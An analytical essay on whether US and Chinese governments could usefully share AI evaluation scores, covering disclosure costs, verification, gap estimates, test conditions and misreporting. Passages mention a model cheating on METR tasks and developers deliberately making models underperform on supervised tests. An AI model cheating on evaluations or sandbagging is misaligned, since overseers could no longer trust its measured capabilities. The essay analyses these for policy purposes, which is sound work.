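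### Why an equal exchange would have unequal costs

A trailing state wants to hide how weak it is and what it depends on. A leader worries more that others could steal, copy or counter its abilities. Oliker and colleagues give these risks as the reasons for a powerful country to keep secrets.

Disclosing the same kind of information can harm one side's security more than the other's. If both governments reported the chips used to achieve each score, the United States could use China's report to adjust its export controls. China could probably do less with the American report, although it controls some minerals that chipmakers need. If both governments reported new abilities as soon as they appeared, the United States would usually report first, so China would get more of the useful warnings.

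Each government would probably try to withhold whatever would hurt it most to reveal. China might leave out its computing figures, and the United States its unreleased models. That would leave mainly the scores of released models, which both governments can already test. The telemetry exchange under New START had a similar weakness, since each side could choose older missiles to report on.

One side could instead offer the other something in exchange for its openness. Carnegie Moscow Center expected China to accept nuclear transparency only in return for American and Russian concessions, and in AI China would probably ask for chips. China could also wait. If it treats chips as Wu expects it to treat missiles, it will become more open about computing once Chinese chipmakers can supply its laboratories, and by then the United States would have less to offer.

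### Verification without parity

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the lessons of arms control to AI. He imagines a US-China agreement to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. He is writing about monitoring chips, not test scores, but much of his argument applies to both.

A large training cluster is easy to notice because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. The same cluster may also be used for commercial and military work, so monitors who checked how much computing a training run had used could learn where a country's bottlenecks were, how quickly it could mobilise more computing, and which data centres served its armed forces.

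Daley argues mainly that fixing one problem with verification can make another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use those doubts to demand more access, and their demands revive the fear of spying. Better analysis might not help, because it could extract more secrets from the same records, including those the rival had stored for years.

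The nuclear test talks of 1963 show how much a government's tolerance for uncertainty can matter. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year allowed underground tests, which could not have been banned without inspections.

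Some nuclear arms control agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. Daley also warns that AI may lack this condition. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader might have no comparable reason for restraint, and it would not want to weaken its advantage by giving its rival warnings. His proposal assumes that both countries expect to keep competing and that neither thinks a small, temporary lead will decide the outcome. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he may not share this assumption.

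The historical record mostly supports this warning. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers only once they were roughly equal. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals, but nobody then thought that a few more battleships would give those rivals permanent control of the world.

### One agreed score

Supporters of shared evaluations can reply that a single score exposes much less than an inspection. Two governments could agree on one hacking test, run it on a practice network and release only the score. Nobody would need to visit a data centre, count chips or read network records. The nearest precedent is the sensor proposed for the 1987 missile treaty.

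Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls filterability. The system should separate the agreed answer from everything else it detects, and the inspected side should be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited verification tasks, but he says nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

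The reply is convincing for vulnerabilities, because a score from a practice network need not reveal a flaw in any real network or how many chips the model used. It is less convincing for rank, because the rival wants to know how capable the model is, and that may be what the discloser wants to hide. The missile sensor could protect Soviet secrets because the Americans needed to know a missile's type, not its design. Vaynman describes the same difficulty with agreements that require states to reveal where their bases are, because a list of bases is also a list of targets, however carefully it is collected.

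A pass-or-fail result would reveal less than a score, although repeated results would reveal more than a single one. Daley warns that even summary reports, if regular, may show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

A score that reveals little about the model is easy to doubt. If American officials suspected that China had tested a weaker model than its best, they would want to inspect the computers that ran the test. The governments could ask a third party to do this, but China would have reason to distrust the inspectors, because the CIA used UN weapons inspection teams to spy on Iraq in the 1990s.

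## Whether evaluation results can be believed and compared

The value of a shared score depends partly on what the recipient could find out without it. The US government already tests Chinese models without asking the Chinese government. Its main AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is responsible for assessing adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but trailed the leading American models. CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

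Chinese companies make their models easy to test independently by publishing the weights. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model itself on cloud-based chips, so it didn't have to send DeepSeek the questions. Chinese testers can't do this with the best American models, which run only on servers that their developers control. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers must send it every question, which the developer can record. Exchanging scores for released models would therefore probably help Beijing more than Washington.

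### Published estimates of the gap

Several organisations have estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models trail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index and compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Its *Open-weight models* added a separate estimate for hacking in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

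| Source | Models compared | Date | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | Top American and top Chinese model | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models, on hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model and earlier closed models, on hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
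| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best released American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight and best closed models | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The 2.7 per cent figure is the least informative. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, and the top American model had 1,503 points to the top Chinese model's 1,464. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage lead means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, people would vote as before, but the American lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent. Votes on everyday answers also reveal little about skills such as hacking.

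A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

Whether developers could have seen the questions matters more. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months before it. CAISI, whose evaluation included private tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was released eight months before it. This difference does not mean DeepSeek lied, since CAISI's own results also varied by test. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks, where both models scored close to the maximum. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting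 programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

CAISI combined its test results into a single scale by assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solved half the time.

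The gap also depends on the skill tested and the length of the task. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

The estimates disagree even on whether the gap is growing. CAISI's figures show it widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The article suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, although CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. On hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

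A single release can also quickly change estimates of the American lead. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one of Arena's coding rankings, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, and probably six. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested it on flaws in the Chrome browser and found it far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI gave this estimate a wide margin of error because it came from only 41 tasks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

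These estimates mainly concern released models. Suppose American companies hold their best models for five months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. If the public gap were six months, the real gap would be ten. If Chinese companies instead held their models longer than American companies did, the real gap would be smaller than the public one.

### How test conditions change a score

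In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. It ran the test with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for instance by showing it a puzzle's current state and managing what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

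The higher score shows what the model can do with good elicitation. A government worried about danger would want to know that, since an attacker would use the best tools available. But a government that wants to know who is ahead needs both sides' models tested with equally good tools. If Washington reported Astra's 99.9 per cent and Beijing tested an equally capable model with the standard harness, the Chinese model could appear 37 points behind.

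Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270, and an intermediate treatment gave 71. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress, more than any published estimate of the gap. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are especially doubtful.

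Differences in computing effort also make scores harder to compare. According to thezvi, Moonshot reported all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores at maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) than the leading American models used in similar tests. CAISI's scores on a common software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits.

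Evaluations can underestimate a model because of how testers run it. Testers who want to keep their questions private often use another company's copy of an open-weight model instead of the Chinese developer's own servers. *How far behind are open models* warns that faults in these copies can make the models look worse than they are. AISI also says it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

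Comparisons can be more reliable than scores if all models are tested under the same conditions. AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used more tasks, each open-weight model matched the same closed model as before.

### Reasons to misreport

Either side might exaggerate its capability, as Khrushchev did, or understate it to avoid provoking its rival. A government that doubts its rival's score therefore can't simply adjust it in one direction.

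Suppose American officials think China is equally likely to be three months or twelve months behind, and China reports a score consistent with twelve. If China would report that score only when it was true, the officials could be certain. But if China would also report it half the time when it was three months behind, the probability that it was twelve months behind would be only two in three.

When an evaluation is supervised, a developer can understate its model's capability more easily than overstate it. It can make a strong model fail by limiting how much computation the model uses, giving it poor tools or training it to answer badly on certain subjects, or it can submit an older model. To make a weak model succeed on hard tasks, the developer would need to know the questions in advance, give the model hidden help or cheat in some other way.

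New questions make this kind of exaggeration harder. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older answers. But new questions don't stop a developer from deliberately making a model underperform, so even a carefully supervised score shows only the minimum the model can do.

Disclosure may not calm a competition. To be reassured, a frightened government would have to believe a low score from its rival, and low scores are the easiest to fake. A high score would be much more convincing but might make the government more afraid.

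Public claims about the gap between US and Chinese AI are no more reliable. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", yet Stanford HAI's report gives a gap of only 0.4 per cent for February 2025. China Daily may have used a different measure, but a reader who saw only its headline figure could not tell.

### What silence would mean

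A state could also refuse to share a result. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an argument that silence reveals bad news when someone can hide information but can't lie about it.

Suppose a state's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the state can prove its score or say nothing. If every state kept quiet, a rival would guess 50. Any state above 50 that wanted to look strong would then prove its score. The rival would now assume that a silent state was between 0 and 50, and guess 25, so states above 25 would also prove their scores. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only a state with a score of 0 had no reason to speak.

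The argument partly fails if disclosure also harms the state. Suppose the test exposes other secrets, and the state considers this as bad as looking 10 points weaker. States that score below 20 would then stay silent. The rival would guess that a silent state scored 10, so a state that scored exactly 20 would look 10 points stronger by proving its score, which would only offset the harm from the exposed secrets. If that harm were equivalent to 30 points, every state below 60 would stay silent, and at 50 points or more none would disclose.

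Unraveling also fails if the rival doesn't know whether a result exists. Beijing might be silent about a hacking test because the model did badly or because nobody had run it. The rival would also learn little from the silence of a government that refused to share any military information, since that government would be silent whatever its score.

The argument also assumes that everyone knows the state wants to look strong. If Beijing wanted to look weak to avoid chip controls, it would have the most reason to disclose low scores, and silence would suggest strength. American officials who didn't know which motive was stronger could conclude little from silence. If they were worried about falling behind, they might still assume the worst, that Beijing had made a breakthrough.

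Unraveling describes companies better, because they usually want customers to think their models are strong. DeepSeek published results on benchmarks where V4 Pro was roughly level with leading American models. CAISI found that the model did worse on several benchmarks DeepSeek had left out, so someone who assumed the missing results were bad would have been right.

### How quickly results go out of date

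Suppose a state's best model can complete ten-hour tasks in January, and the task length doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. By July, the length will have grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the state's best model will be able to complete tasks of about 28 hours. A rival that receives the January result in July and treats it as current will underestimate the state's capability on this measure by a factor of about 2.8. If the result were a year old, the factor would be eight.

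Old results distort the comparison less if both are the same age. If both countries improve at the same rate, a lead of six months in January is still a lead of six months in July. But if the United States shares a result from June and China shares one from December of the same year, an American lead of six months would look like a tie.

The Arena figure that Global Times cited in November was eight months old. That is enough time for two doublings, and both Mythos and Kimi K3 had appeared in the meantime.

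A recipient that knows when a test was run can adjust the result for the usual rate of progress since then. If the sender had slowed down, the recipient would overestimate its current capabilities.

### What would make a result convincing

A common test makes the two governments' scores comparable. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing what a test measures and how it works, while keeping the questions and answers private. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly this way. For a US-China test, each government could write half the tasks, so that neither could fill the test with the subjects its own models are best at.

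The two governments would also have to keep changing the tasks. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses a formal model to show that a developer that knows the tasks will train narrowly for them. A random selection of hidden tasks gives it more reason to improve broadly, but each test reveals something about what the next may contain. Suppose 1,000 tasks matter and each exchange reveals 50. In one version of the model, the upper limit on the resulting loss of broad capability reaches 9 per cent of its maximum after two exchanges and 50 per cent after twenty. The governments could slow this by revealing fewer tasks each time, but the scores would then depend more on luck.

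For effort to be comparable, evaluations would need the same limits on computing and time and the same rule for handling cheating. The governments could report two scores, one from a shared harness and one with the developer's best tools. The shared-harness score would be better for comparing models. The score with the developer's tools would be better for judging danger, but it might reveal elicitation methods that the developer wanted to keep secret.

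Each result would need the date of the test and the date the developer finished the model. Testers could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's file, a short code that changes if the file changes, to show later which version they tested.

Checking results independently is the hardest part. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, but they belong to allied governments and the model's weights were public. An unreleased American or Chinese model would probably have to stay on its developer's computers. Inspectors could watch the test and bring new tasks, using each task only once because the developer might record it. They could confirm that the named model had produced the answers, but they could not reliably tell whether the developer had made it underperform or had a better model elsewhere.
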